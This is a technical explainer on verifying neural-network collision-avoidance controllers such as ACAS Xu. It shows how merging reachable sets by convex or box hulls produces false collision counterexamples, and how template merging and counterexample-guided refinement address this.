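# Merging reachable sets by convex hull when verifying neural-network controllers, and the false collisions it causes

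## Neural networks that steer by choosing from a few commands, and how their safety is checked

A neural-network controller is software that steers a machine by passing measurements through a trained neural network. Many such controllers pick one command from a short list, such as turn left, turn right or carry on, rather than output a steering angle or throttle setting. To prove that such a controller never causes a collision, engineers compute every state the vehicle could reach and check that none is a collision. The computation handles whole sets of states at once, and the number of sets can multiply whenever more than one command is possible. Many verification programs therefore merge several sets into one enclosing convex shape, which is one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. The smallest such shape is the convex hull of the sets. The hull usually also contains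 states that the vehicle can never reach, and if one of those is a collision, the program reports a danger that does not exist.

Much of the research on this problem uses one test case: ACAS Xu, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System for unmanned aircraft.

### ACAS Xu and its 45 networks

Once a second, ACAS Xu uses the position and motion of a nearby aircraft, the intruder, to choose one of five turn commands for its own aircraft, the ownship. The aviation literature calls these commands advisories. "Clear of conflict" means no turn, weak left and weak right mean a turn of 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and strong right mean 3 degrees per second. If left turns count as positive, the commands are 0, +1.5, −1.5, +3 and −3.

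The original design uses a lookup table, not a neural network. Its developers treated an encounter as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of successive decisions under uncertainty, and computed a score for every advisory in every situation. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe the resulting table as a grid of 120 million situations with five scores each, or 600 million numbers. It takes up more than 2 GB, even after the developers shrank it by a factor of 180. Certified aircraft computers have little memory, and Julian and colleagues estimated that a version under 120 MB would fit.

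To address this, they trained a neural network to reproduce the table's scores. One large network needed only 2.4 MB but took fifty times as long as a table lookup, too slow for a system that may face 30 intruders and has one second to respond. So they divided the table by two of its seven variables, the previous advisory (five values) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values), and trained a small network on each of the 45 parts. Only one small network runs for each state, and this is slightly faster than a table lookup.

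| Symbol | Quantity | Role |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | distance from ownship to intruder | network input |
| θ | direction of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | network input |
| ψ | heading of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | network input |
| v_own | speed of the ownship | network input |
| v_int | speed of the intruder | network input |
| τ | time until loss of vertical separation | selects the network |
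| a_prev | previous advisory | selects the network |

Verification research mostly uses an early set of prototypes, which Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) introduced to the field in *Reluplex*. Each of these 45 networks has six hidden layers of 50 nodes, slightly wider than the 45 nodes per layer that Julian and colleagues report. A hidden node computes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it, adds a constant, and replaces the result by zero if it is negative. That last operation is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. All 45 networks together occupy less than 3 MB. Their five outputs are scores for the five advisories, and the lowest score wins. (In the original table the highest score wins, so papers differ on whether they take a minimum or a maximum.)

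The networks remain a research proposal. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) estimate that even the thinned table needs at least 4 GiB of memory, while the latest variants of one current flight-management computer have 512 MB. They present neural compression as a solution that still has to pass certification.

Each advisory affects the next one in two ways. It turns the ownship, which changes the distance and angles a second later, and it selects the network that will process them. If both aircraft fly at the same altitude, as in most analyses, τ stays at zero and only five of the 45 networks are used, one per previous advisory. The controller and aircraft together form a closed loop. Each advisory stays in force for one second, which is one control step.

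The system is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions. *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, by Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, gives the usual definition, in which two aircraft are less than 500 ft apart horizontally and less than 100 ft apart vertically at the same time. When both aircraft are at the same altitude, the intruder must never enter a circle of radius 500 ft around the ownship.

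### Why testing the network alone is not enough

The developers of ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu, evaluated it on 1.5 million simulated encounters. Simulation covers only finitely many of the infinitely many possible starting points, so it can expose a fault but cannot prove that none exists. Katz and colleagues wanted proofs, so they built a solver that searches for any input that violates a given property of a network. One of the ten properties they tried is that the network does not output "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and coming closer. The solver proved this for all 42 networks on which they tested it. Another is that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow. This property failed on 35 of the 36 networks for which the solver reached an answer. The team judged this acceptable because the networks are strongly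 biased towards repeating the previous advisory, which may have been a turn.

All ten properties concern a single evaluation of a network, and none covers how an aircraft moves. This is a serious gap, because whether the aircraft stay apart depends on the whole sequence of advisories and on the distance each turn gains. For example, a controller could always command a strong turn when the intruder is near, but alternate between left and right. It would pass the test "near intruder, strong turn" every second, while the aircraft's heading swung back and forth by three degrees and its path stayed almost straight.

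Checking properties of the network alone does not establish that the whole system is safe, so Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, call these properties "sanity checks". Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, found real collisions when they ran the prototype networks in the closed loop. Network-only tests are still common. ACAS Xu remains a benchmark in the annual contest for neural-network verification tools, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each problem in that contest consists of a network, a condition on its inputs and outputs, and a time limit.

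### Reachable sets

Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, state the closed-loop problem formally. The state of the loop at any moment is a pair (s, u), where s is a vector of physical quantities and u is the command in force. For two aircraft at equal altitude, s contains the intruder's position (x, y) and heading ψ relative to the ownship, and the two aircraft's speeds. Let I be the set of allowed starting states and E the set of collision states, those with √(x² + y²) < 500 ft.

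The reachable set at time t consists of every state that some run starting in I occupies at time t. Let R be the union of these sets from time zero up to the end of the period under study. The system is safe over that period if R and E have no state in common:

R ∩ E = ∅.

No algorithm can settle this question for every system. Clavière and colleagues cite older results showing that the problem is undecidable for plants (the engineering term for the systems being controlled) with non-linear motion, whatever the controller. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, proved that it is undecidable even when the plant only adopts the network's output as its next state. In their setting, a feedforward ReLU network repeatedly computes the control input from the current state, with no limit on the number of rounds.

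In their proof, Schilling and Zimmermann build a network that simulates a two-counter machine, a minimal kind of program that can add one to a counter, subtract one, or jump to another line if a counter is zero. No algorithm can tell for every such program whether it will ever stop. The network's three inputs and three outputs represent the line number and the two counters, and each pass through the network executes one instruction. The loop therefore reaches the state "line number = stop" exactly when the program halts, so a general method for deciding reachability would also solve the halting problem. Six hidden layers, integer weights and a single starting state are enough for the proof.

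The theorem does not apply directly to ACAS Xu. A plant whose state was just the latest of five commands would have only five states, and a computer could list them all. Undecidability means only that no single procedure can give the correct answer for every system in the class, so it may still be possible to verify a particular system. Bak and Tran note that if the plant is linear and the controller is a ReLU network, the exact reachable set over a fixed number of steps can be computed, though this takes a lot of computation when the set of starting states is large.

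In practice, verifiers compute an over-approximation, a larger set A that is guaranteed to contain R. If A ∩ E = ∅, then R ∩ E = ∅, because R lies inside A. A method is sound if its verdict "safe" is always right, so a method that checks an over-approximation is sound. A method is complete if every violation it reports is real. Checking an over-approximation is not complete in general, because A can intersect E when R does not.

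### One control step

Clavière and colleagues use the term "symbolic state" for a box of possible vehicle states paired with one command that is in force for all of them. In one of their examples, the intruder is 8,000 to 8,500 ft ahead of the ownship and up to 20 ft to its left, with a relative heading between 3.10 and 3.14 radians, so it approaches almost head-on. The ownship flies at 700 ft/s, the intruder flies at 600 ft/s, and the command is "clear of conflict".

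The analysis first encloses the motion. An aircraft with speed v, heading φ and turn rate u moves according to

x′ = v cos φ,  y′ = v sin φ,  φ′ = u,

where the prime stands for the rate of change. Since u is constant during the step, the network plays no part in this calculation. Clavière and colleagues use validated simulation, a form of numerical integration that also computes a guaranteed bound on its own error. It produces one box that contains all states the system can pass through during the second, and a tighter box for the states at the end of it.

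The larger box should be compared with the collision circle, because checking only the beginning and end of each step could miss a collision. In the head-on example, the two aircraft close at almost 1,300 ft/s and the circle is 1,000 ft across, so an intruder could enter and leave the circle in less than a second. Bak and Tran check only once a second. They state this simplification and mention that standard techniques would extend their method to continuous time.

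The analysis next bounds the scores, using whichever of the five networks corresponds to the command in force. It converts the box of positions into ranges for the distance ρ and the angle θ, and passes these ranges through the network layer by layer. For example, suppose a node computes 3a − 8b + 6 and then applies the ReLU operation, and a and b each lie between 1 and 2. The weighted sum ranges from −7, at a = 1 and b = 2, to 4, at a = 2 and b = 1, so the node's value after ReLU lies between 0 and 4. Repeating this through all the layers gives a lower and an upper bound for each of the five scores. ReluVal, the tool that Clavière and colleagues use, also passes symbolic formulas for the bounds through the layers, which keeps the bounds tighter.

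The analysis uses these bounds to list the advisories that the network could choose. The network chooses the advisory with the lowest score, so the analysis rules out an advisory only if its lower bound exceeds another advisory's upper bound. For example, if strong left scores between 0 and 2, weak left between 1 and 3, and the other three above 5, the list contains strong left and weak left.

Such a list can include commands the controller would never choose. Suppose that in this example strong left scores z and weak left scores z + 1, where z depends on the encounter and ranges from 0 to 2. Strong left always wins because its score is one point lower. The separate bounds, 0 to 2 for strong left and 1 to 3 for weak left, omit this relationship, so they allow an impossible case in which strong left scores 2 and weak left scores 1. Weak left therefore stays on the list.

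The analysis creates a new symbolic state for each advisory on the list, pairing that advisory with the box for the end of the second. This step, called branching, can turn one symbolic state into as many as five. The analysis then repeats the procedure from each new state. The worst-case number of symbolic states grows exponentially with the number of steps, so many tools merge some of them along the way.

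Papers differ on when an advisory takes effect. In the model of Clavière and colleagues, the network processes the state at the start of a step and its advisory takes effect at the start of the next, so the computer has up to a second to compute it. Bak and Tran assume that the aircraft follows each advisory immediately.

### Boxes, zonotopes and star sets

A box is a product of intervals, with one lower and one upper bound for each quantity. Boxes are still used because they take little memory to store and are easy to propagate. For example, the method in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) encloses every over-approximation in a box. But a box cannot represent any relation between two quantities. If the states lie along a diagonal line, the box around them is a full rectangle. The excess also accumulates, since each step starts from the box the previous step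 produced. According to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), early methods of this family frequently had large over-approximation errors.

A zonotope is the set of all points formed by adding fixed vectors to a centre, each vector multiplied by its own coefficient between −1 and 1. In the two-score example, the centre (1, 2) and the single vector (1, 1) describe exactly the pairs (z, z + 1), so weak left correctly drops off the list.

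A star set goes one step further and allows any linear constraints on the coefficients. It has a centre c, basis vectors v₁, …, vₘ and a system of linear inequalities Cα ≤ d, and it contains the points

c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ for all α with Cα ≤ d.

Every convex polyhedron can be written as a star set. To apply a linear map, a program transforms the centre and the basis vectors and keeps the inequalities unchanged. To intersect the star set with a half-space, it adds one inequality. Both operations are exact. Other papers call essentially the same representation a constrained zonotope or an AH-polytope.

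How much this helps depends on the choice of variables. The equations of motion above are non-linear because they contain sines and cosines. Bak and Tran replace each aircraft's heading and speed with the two components of its velocity, which gives eight variables for the two aircraft. For a fixed turn rate, the motion over one step is then a linear map, which can be applied to a star set without error. The conversion to distance and angles for the network is still non-linear.

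### "Safe" and "not proved safe"

If the over-approximation contains no collision, no run of the model collides. This guarantee covers only the model. In the analyses by Clavière and colleagues and by Bak and Tran, the intruder flies straight at constant speed and the ownship carries out each advisory perfectly. The guarantee also depends on the solver's arithmetic. Katz and colleagues used ordinary floating-point numbers for speed, added safeguards against rounding errors, and listed guaranteed soundness as a goal for later work.

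If the over-approximation contains a collision, the controller is only "not proved safe". The colliding state may belong to R, in which case the controller is dangerous, or it may lie in the excess that the enclosures added. Julian and Kochenderfer say their own method cannot prove the real system unsafe, because over-approximation errors alone could account for a collision it finds.

A spurious counterexample is a violation that appears in the over-approximation but that no real run of the system produces. The extra advisory from the control step above is enough to cause one. Suppose a strong left turn takes the ownship clear of the intruder and a weak left turn does not. The real controller always commands the strong turn, but the analysis also follows the branch with the weak turn, which enters the 500 ft circle seconds later.

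To find out whether a counterexample is real, an engineer can pick starting states from the suspect region and simulate them with the actual networks. A run that ends in a collision proves the system unsafe, but the counterexample may still be real after a thousand runs without one, because the dangerous starting state may lie between those tested. The engineer can also split the starting set into smaller pieces and repeat the analysis on each, which may tighten the enclosures enough to remove a false collision.

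## Why merging keeps the number of sets small and how it creates false collisions

If a controller can choose among P commands, one symbolic state can become P after one control step. Each of these can become P again, so two steps can give P² symbolic states, and q steps can give

P × P × … × P = P^q.

Clavière and colleagues follow each ACAS Xu encounter for up to 20 steps. With P = 5, the worst case is 5²⁰, or about 9.5 × 10¹³ symbolic states. The analysis must also process all the earlier ones on the way. Call it one propagation to enclose the motion of one symbolic state over one step and bound the network's scores. The number of propagations is then

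1 + P + P² + … + P^(q−1) = (P^q − 1) / (P − 1),

which is about 2.4 × 10¹³ here. At a thousand propagations per second, a single starting set would take about 750 years.

Each starting state has exactly one run, because both the motion and the controller are deterministic. Branching occurs only in the analysis, when a set allows more than one command, so the number of sets grows faster the more often this happens. If every set allowed two commands, one set would become about a million after 20 steps. If one set in ten allowed two and the rest allowed one, the number would grow by 10% per step and reach only about seven.

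The same problem occurs when a network outputs continuous control values instead of choosing from a list of commands. *Reachable Set Estimation and Safety Verification for Piecewise Linear Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Xiang, Tran and colleagues, 2018) studies this case for ReLU networks. Each node in a ReLU layer is either on or off, so a layer of n nodes has 2ⁿ on/off patterns, and for any one pattern the layer is an affine map (a linear map plus a constant). The paper's exact method cuts the incoming set into one polytope (a bounded convex polyhedron) per pattern. The number of polytopes rises quickly from step to step, and the computation becomes intractable over long periods. *Aggregation Strategies in Reachable Set Computation of Hybrid Systems* (Duggirala and Bak, 2019) describes a similar explosion for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switches, where the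 number of paths grows exponentially with the number of switches.

### A cap on the number of sets

Merging prevents this growth if the analysis keeps at most Γ sets at each step, because q steps then need at most qΓ propagations. With q = 20 and Γ = 5, that is at most 100 propagations instead of 2.4 × 10¹³. Doubling the period to 40 steps doubles the maximum to 200. Clavière and colleagues point out that the total time is linear in q only if each propagation takes a bounded time. They describe Γ as a trade-off, since a larger value makes the analysis more accurate but slower.

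The analysis merges only sets that share a command, starting with the closest pair. If it merged a set under "strong left" with a set under "strong right", it would have to consider every state in the merged set under both commands, and most of those combinations would not occur in the real system.

The analysis merges only sets that share a command, and all P commands may be present at once, so Γ cannot be smaller than P. When Γ = P = 5, five sets can branch into 25, five for each command. To get back to five, the analysis must merge the five sets for each command into one, however far apart they are.

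Xiang and colleagues could go further and keep one set in total, because a single network processes every state in their system. After each step, they replace the whole collection of polytopes with its convex hull.

### What the hull adds

The convex hull of a set S consists of all weighted averages of its points:

conv(S) = { λ₁s₁ + … + λₖsₖ : sᵢ ∈ S, λᵢ ≥ 0, λ₁ + … + λₖ = 1 }.

For two sets K and L that are already convex, averages of one point from each are enough:

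conv(K ∪ L) = { (1 − λ)a + λb : a ∈ K, b ∈ L, 0 ≤ λ ≤ 1 }.

The hull therefore consists of all line segments joining a point of K to a point of L. It contains both sets, so merging keeps the analysis sound, as Xiang and colleagues prove for their safety test. Points in the hull that belong to neither set can cause false collisions.

*The convexification effect of Minkowski summation* (Fradelizi, Madiman and colleagues, 2017) surveys several measures of how far a set is from being convex. Two of these are the volume that the convex hull adds and the largest distance from any point of the hull to the original set. For closed and bounded sets, this distance is zero only if the set is convex. The table applies both measures to a pair of unit squares, [0, 1] × [0, 1] and [2, 3] × [2, 3], using the convex hull and then the box hull.

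| Enclosure | Area | Added area | Largest distance to the two squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| the two squares, kept apart | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| convex hull | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| box hull | 9 | 7 | 2 |

The convex hull is a hexagon, the 3 × 3 box without two corner triangles of area 2 each. The difference in volume between the convex hull and the box hull grows quickly with the number of dimensions. In five dimensions, two unit cubes placed the same way have a total volume of 2, a convex hull of volume 11 and a box hull of volume 3⁵ = 243.

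A box hull takes very little computation, because for each quantity a program only takes the smaller of the two lower bounds and the larger of the two upper bounds. A convex hull is also easy to write down if the program stores each polyhedron as a list of corners, since it can pool the lists. But many operations need a list of inequalities instead. Bagnara, Hill and Zaffanella (2009), in *Exact Join Detection for Convex Polyhedra and Other Numerical Abstractions*, note that converting between the two lists takes exponential time in the worst case, although good implementations are useful in practice.

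### Merging before or after the motion

Suppose that K and L share a command and that the motion over one step is an affine map T(s) = Ms + c. Because the weights (1 − λ) and λ add up to one,

T((1 − λ)a + λb) = (1 − λ)T(a) + λT(b).

Every point on the line from a to b therefore moves to the corresponding point on the line from T(a) to T(b), and it follows that

T(conv(K ∪ L)) = conv(T(K) ∪ T(L)).

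Merging before the motion gives the same result as merging after it. According to Fradelizi and colleagues, an invertible affine map with matrix M multiplies the volume that merging adds by |det M|. In the variables that Bak and Tran use, this factor is 1 for straight flight and for steady turns, so the motion neither increases nor reduces the added volume until the command changes.

This property holds only for affine motion, and the motion of an aircraft is not affine in the usual variables of heading and speed. It also fails for box hulls when the motion includes rotation. For example, rotating the plane clockwise by 45 degrees moves the points (0, 0) and (1, 1) to (0, 0) and (√2, 0), and the box around them is a line segment with no area. If the program merges the points before the rotation, it has to rotate a unit square, and the box around the rotated square has an area of 2.

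### How far a false state can be from a real one

Let p = (1 − λ)a + λb be any point in the convex hull of K and L, with a in K and b in L. Its distance from a is λ|a − b| and its distance from b is (1 − λ)|a − b|. Since λ and 1 − λ cannot both exceed one half, p is within ½|a − b| of a or b. Every point of the hull is therefore at most D/2 from a state in K or L, where D is the largest distance between any two points of K ∪ L. If K and L are single points, their midpoint is exactly D/2 from each.

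If the program merges more than two sets at once, the bound is slightly weaker. For example, the centre of an equilateral triangle with side D is about 0.58 D from each corner. In n dimensions, the limit is D√(n / (2(n + 1))), which is always below 0.71 D, by Jung's theorem, which Fradelizi and colleagues cite. Box hulls can exceed these limits. The box around the points (0, 0) and (1, 1) has a corner at (1, 0) that is 1 away from both, although half the distance between them is only about 0.71.

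The bound shows when a merge is harmless, at least at the moment it happens. If D is measured in positions only and a false state lies inside the 500 ft collision circle, then some state in K or L lies within 500 + D/2 feet of the ownship. Merging two sets that together span 200 ft can therefore cause an immediate false collision only if the intruder could already be within 600 ft of the ownship.

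However, nothing limits D itself, and two reachable sets with the same command can be far apart. Duggirala and Bak warn in *Aggregation Strategies in Reachable Set Computation of Hybrid Systems* that merging can in theory lead to unbounded error, and that in practice it is often the reason a safety proof fails.

### A false collision, step by step

The following encounter is made up for illustration. Let x be the intruder's position to the right of the ownship and y its position ahead, both in feet. The analysis has reached two symbolic states, both with the command "clear of conflict":

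K = [−1500, −900] × [2000, 2400],
L = [900, 1500] × [2000, 2400].

The aircraft fly towards each other on parallel courses, so each step reduces y by 400 ft and leaves x unchanged. An intruder from K passes on the left and an intruder from L passes on the right. The controller outputs "clear of conflict" at all of these positions.

The two sets have the same range of y, so their convex hull and their box hull are the same rectangle, [−1500, 1500] × [2000, 2400]. The table gives the smallest distance between the aircraft when the analysis keeps the sets separate and when it merges them at the start.

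| Steps after the merge | Range of y (ft) | Smallest distance, kept apart (ft) | Smallest distance, merged (ft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2000 to 2400 | 2193 | 2000 |
| 3 | 800 to 1200 | 1204 | 800 |
| 4 | 400 to 800 | 985 | 400 |
| 5 | 0 to 400 | 900 | 0 |

If K and L are kept separate, the aircraft never come within 900 ft of each other. The merged set enters the 500 ft circle during the fourth step, and after the fifth it contains the point (0, 0), where both aircraft are in the same place. That point started at (0, 2000), halfway between (−900, 2000) in K and (900, 2000) in L, and stayed halfway between the real runs from those two points until it reached the ownship.

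An analysis like that of Clavière and colleagues still finds the false collision, even though a real controller would presumably turn for an intruder at (0, 2000), in line with the property that Katz and colleagues proved for head-on encounters. The merged set contains states that lead to "clear of conflict" and perhaps others that lead to a turn, and the analysis applies each possible command to the whole box. It therefore applies "clear of conflict" to the false state at (0, 2000) too.

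Merging doesn't cause a false collision if both sets are on the same side. If L were [−2300, −1700] × [2000, 2400], further to the left than K, the hull would be [−2300, −900] × [2000, 2400]. The hull would contain a strip of false states with x between −1700 and −1500, but every state in the hull would still pass at least 900 ft to the left.

A geometric test separates the two cases. The positions from which straight flight leads to a collision form a strip 1,000 ft wide ahead of the ownship, with rounded ends. This strip is convex, so the hull of two sets avoids it exactly when a straight line separates the strip from both sets. Such a line exists for two sets on the left, but not for one on the left and one on the right. Two sets with the same command can still lie on opposite sides, because "clear of conflict" is the right choice for passing on either side. Collision avoidance naturally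 produces such pairs, since it is meant to send aircraft past each other on one side or the other.

Xiang and colleagues report a case of the same kind in a small system with randomly chosen numbers. The system has two state variables and a network with four hidden nodes, and it can start anywhere in the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1]. The unsafe region is a square of the same size centred at (4, 4). Over five steps, the hulls stay clear of this region, which proves the system safe for that period. Over ten steps, the hulls overlap it, although none of 400 simulated runs enters it. The team rightly calls this result "uncertain", because the overlap may come entirely from the merging but the 400 runs do not prove that it does.

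### A false command

In the collision example, the false state stayed between two real runs because all three received the same command. If a false state receives a different command than its neighbours do, it can move away from them.

In another invented example, a controller's only input is the sideways position x of an obstacle. It turns if |x| is below 200 ft and holds its course otherwise. Holding leaves x unchanged, and turning adds 300 ft to x in each step. The analysis has two sets, [−600, −400] and [400, 600]. The controller holds its course throughout both sets, so they stay where they are and never branch.

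Merging them gives [−600, 600], which contains all the positions between −200 and 200 ft, so "turn" appears possible. After one step, the analysis has two branches, [−600, 600] for "hold" and [−300, 900] for "turn". Both still contain positions between −200 and 200 ft, so both branch again. After three steps there are eight branches, while the unmerged analysis would still have two. A program could drop the duplicates among the eight, but four different intervals would remain.

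The merge removed one set but then caused more branching than it had saved. If the analysis also caps the number of sets, it must now merge some of the new branches, which widens the intervals further. For example, after two steps the branches whose latest command was "turn" are [−300, 900] and [0, 1200], and their hull is [−300, 1200]. The real positions are still within the two original intervals, each 200 ft wide.

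The false states also move far beyond the earlier error bound. At the merge, no false position was more than 400 ft from a real one. Three turns in a row lead to the interval [300, 1500], whose far end is 900 ft from the nearest real position. The bound of D/2 holds at the merge, and it still holds under a shared affine motion if D is the current diameter. It does not hold for a state that follows a command no real run receives.

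An analysis can reduce this damage by cutting the merged interval at the decision boundary, so that only positions between −200 and 200 continue under "turn". The turn branch then starts smaller, but it contains only false states. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* uses controllers that sort their inputs into finitely many cells, so that all the states in a box get one exact action. A hull that covered cells with different actions would no longer have a single action.

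Errors of this kind add to the wrapping effect, the excess that enclosures accumulate from step to step. *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes* (2022) proposes to limit that excess by adapting the shape of the enclosing polyhedron to the reachable set at each step. A closer fit reduces the excess around one connected set, but any convex shape that encloses two separate sets must also include the gap between them.

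### When merging is exact

A merge is exact if the enclosure contains no states outside the original sets. For the convex hull, this happens precisely when the union is already convex. The program then stores the same states in fewer sets.

Bagnara and colleagues give a test for two closed convex polyhedra. For bounded ones, it amounts to looking for a corner of the first polyhedron and one of its inequalities such that

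- the corner lies exactly on the boundary that the inequality describes,
- some point of the second polyhedron violates the inequality, and
- the corner does not belong to the second polyhedron.

The merge is inexact if and only if such a pair exists. In one of their examples, the first triangle has corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the second has corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (2, 2). The triangles overlap, but their hull is the square [0, 2] × [0, 2], which also contains points in neither triangle, such as (1, 2). The test detects this at the corner (0, 2), which is outside the second triangle and lies on the boundary of the first triangle's constraint x + y ≤ 2, a boundary that the second triangle crosses.

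For boxes, they prove a simpler condition that a program can check in time proportional to the number of quantities. It is equivalent to saying that the box hull of two non-empty boxes is exact if one box contains the other, or if their ranges match in every quantity but one and overlap or touch in that one. In their example, [0, 1] × [0, 2] and [3, 4] × [0, 2] fail because of the gap between 1 and 3. The boxes [0, 1] × [0, 2] and [0, 4] × [1, 2] overlap, but they fail because neither contains the other and their ranges differ in both quantities. In each case, the box hull is [0, 4] × [0, 2], which includes the false point (2, 0).

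This rule is strict for aircraft. The boxes of Clavière and colleagues cover x, y, heading and two speeds. The speeds are constant, but two boxes would still have to agree exactly in two of the other three quantities, and boxes that reach the same area after different turns will seldom do so. A merge doesn't have to be exact to be safe, though. In the collision example, the two sets on the left have a 200 ft gap between them, so their merge is inexact but still harmless.

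Checking pairs can also miss an exact merge of a larger group. For example, four 1 × 2 rectangles arranged in a pinwheel around a unit square form a 3 × 3 square with it, but no two of the five pieces form a rectangle. Bagnara and colleagues therefore distinguish collections in which no pair merges exactly from those in which no group of any size does.

Even an exact merge can reduce precision at the next decision, because bounds on a network's scores usually become looser as the input set grows. In the example where strong left scores z, weak left scores z + 1 and the lowest score wins, suppose z ranges from 0 to 0.8 in one set and from 0.8 to 1.6 in its neighbour. In the first set, strong left scores at most 0.8 and weak left at least 1. In the second, strong left scores at most 1.6 and weak left at least 1.8. Bounding each score separately therefore rules out weak left in both sets. The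 merged set is the interval from 0 to 1.6, which is exactly their union. Over this interval, strong left can score as much as 1.6 and weak left as little as 1. The separate bounds no longer rule out weak left, so the analysis creates a branch for it that contains no real run.

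## Convex-hull merging in hybrid-system tools, and undoing it when a counterexample is false

Engineers first met the trade-off between the number of sets and the number of false alarms in hybrid systems, before it arose with neural-network controllers. Hybrid systems move continuously but sometimes switch between laws of motion. *Symbolic Model Checking of Hybrid Systems Using Template Polyhedra* (Sankaranarayanan, Dang and Ivančić, 2008) gives the example of a circuit that charges a capacitor from a 5-volt source until its voltage reaches 4.5 volts, discharges it until the voltage falls to 0.5 volts, and repeats. Charging and discharging are the system's two modes, and the condition for a switch, such as "at least 4.5 volts", is called a guard.

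A switch can turn one set into many because its timing is uncertain. If the circuit has a time constant of two seconds and the capacitor starts between 0 and 1 volt, it reaches 4.5 volts after 4.16 to 4.61 seconds. A program that advances in steps of 0.01 seconds finds about 45 steps at which some states switch, and each step sends a separate set into the next mode. If every switch turns one set into m sets, η switches can produce m^η, as Duggirala and Bak note in *Aggregation Strategies in Reachable Set Computation of Hybrid Systems*. A controller with five commands splits a set into at most five at each decision, but a single switch with uncertain timing can produce hundreds.

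### Merging with a template or a convex hull

Most tools therefore merge the sets that enter the same mode. One way to do this is with a template, a list of directions h₁, …, hₖ that the user fixes in advance. The program stores only how far a set extends in each direction, so every set has the form

h₁·x ≤ c₁, …, hₖ·x ≤ cₖ.

The method merges two sets by taking the larger of their two bounds in each direction. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues point out that this avoids listing a polyhedron's corners, which is slow.

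The result depends on the directions. For the two unit squares in the previous section, [0, 1] × [0, 1] and [2, 3] × [2, 3], the four axis directions give the box hull. Adding the directions x − y and y − x gives the constraints x − y ≤ 1 and y − x ≤ 1, which cut off two corners of the box and leave exactly the convex hull. Adding x + y and −x − y instead removes nothing.

Duggirala and Bak apply templates to star sets. They rewrite all the stars in a mode with the same centre and basis vectors, so that the stars differ only in the constraints on their coefficients. For each star and each direction, their method then solves a linear program, which maximises a linear expression under linear constraints. Merging 40 stars with 12 directions therefore takes 480 linear programs. To split the merged set into two groups of 20 later, the method can reuse all 480 results and only has to take the maxima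 again within each group.

They use the axis directions and some directions that depend on the motion in the mode, and leave the best choice to later work. *Dynamics-aware subspace identification for decomposed aggregation in the reachability analysis* (2020) compares a choice based on the motion with principal component analysis, a standard statistical method for finding the main directions of a set of points. The reachable sets were up to ten times more accurate, but the computational complexity was higher.

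The second strategy in Duggirala and Bak's paper computes the exact convex hull. Every point of the hull is a weighted average of points from the original sets, so the program can list the constraints of all these sets together and treat the weights and the points being averaged as extra unknowns. This takes little time, but the hull's description is about as long as those of all the merged sets combined. If every switch merges ten sets, the description grows about tenfold at each switch, or about a thousandfold after three. The number of sets stays small, but every later check on the merged set becomes slower.

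A program can also merge sets only partly. *Reachability of Hybrid Systems in Space-Time* (Frehse, 2015) describes an algorithm that does this in SpaceEx, a verification tool for hybrid systems with linear motion. The user sets an error limit, and the algorithm looks for the smallest number of convex pieces that stay within that limit. In an example with a falling object, it needs eight pieces for an error limit of 0.1 and two for a limit of 1.

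An older SpaceEx algorithm uses a single template polyhedron to enclose all the states that make a mode switch. Frehse ran this algorithm and a newer one on a model of a voltage converter that switches every 25 microseconds. The older algorithm's error grew so quickly that the analysis diverged within 50 steps, while the newer one completed all 1,000 steps in about 900 seconds.

### The refinement loop

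An error limit applies everywhere, although extra precision helps only where false states lead to a violation. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement uses the violations themselves to decide where to add precision. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2000), in *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*, developed it for programs and digital circuits, which have finitely many states. They credit Kurshan's earlier "localization reduction" with the idea of using counterexamples for this purpose. Their method works as follows:

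1. Group the states into a smaller, abstract model that still allows every real behaviour.
2. Search the abstract model for a violation. If there is none, the real system is safe.
3. Test whether a real run can follow the same path. If so, report the violation.
4. If not, split a group so that the false path disappears, and return to step 2.

One example is a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. The abstract model combines green and yellow into one state, "go", so the change from green to yellow becomes a step from "go" to itself. The model therefore allows the light to stay in "go" forever, although the real light always returns to red. Splitting "go" into green and yellow removes this spurious counterexample.

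A group can usually be split in many ways, and Clarke and colleagues prove that finding the coarsest split that removes a given counterexample is NP-hard. They use a faster heuristic instead. Using it, they found a subtle error after three refinements in a Fujitsu circuit design that had about 500 latches (one-bit memory cells) and that two other model checkers could not handle.

Clarke, Fehnker and colleagues (2003), in *Verification of Hybrid Systems Based on Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, extended the loop to hybrid systems. To test an abstract path through the groups S₀, S₁, …, Sₖ, they compute

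R₀ = S₀,  Rᵢ = succ(Rᵢ₋₁) ∩ Sᵢ,

where succ(R) is the set of all states that can directly follow a state in R. If one of the sets Rᵢ is empty, no real run follows the path. The program then removes the false transition and splits the earlier groups on the path into the part that the path can reach and the rest.

This version has weaker guarantees. A hybrid system has infinitely many states, so the loop may never end. A program also often cannot compute succ exactly. If it over-approximates succ, a "safe" verdict is still valid, but a path can pass the test even though no real run follows it.

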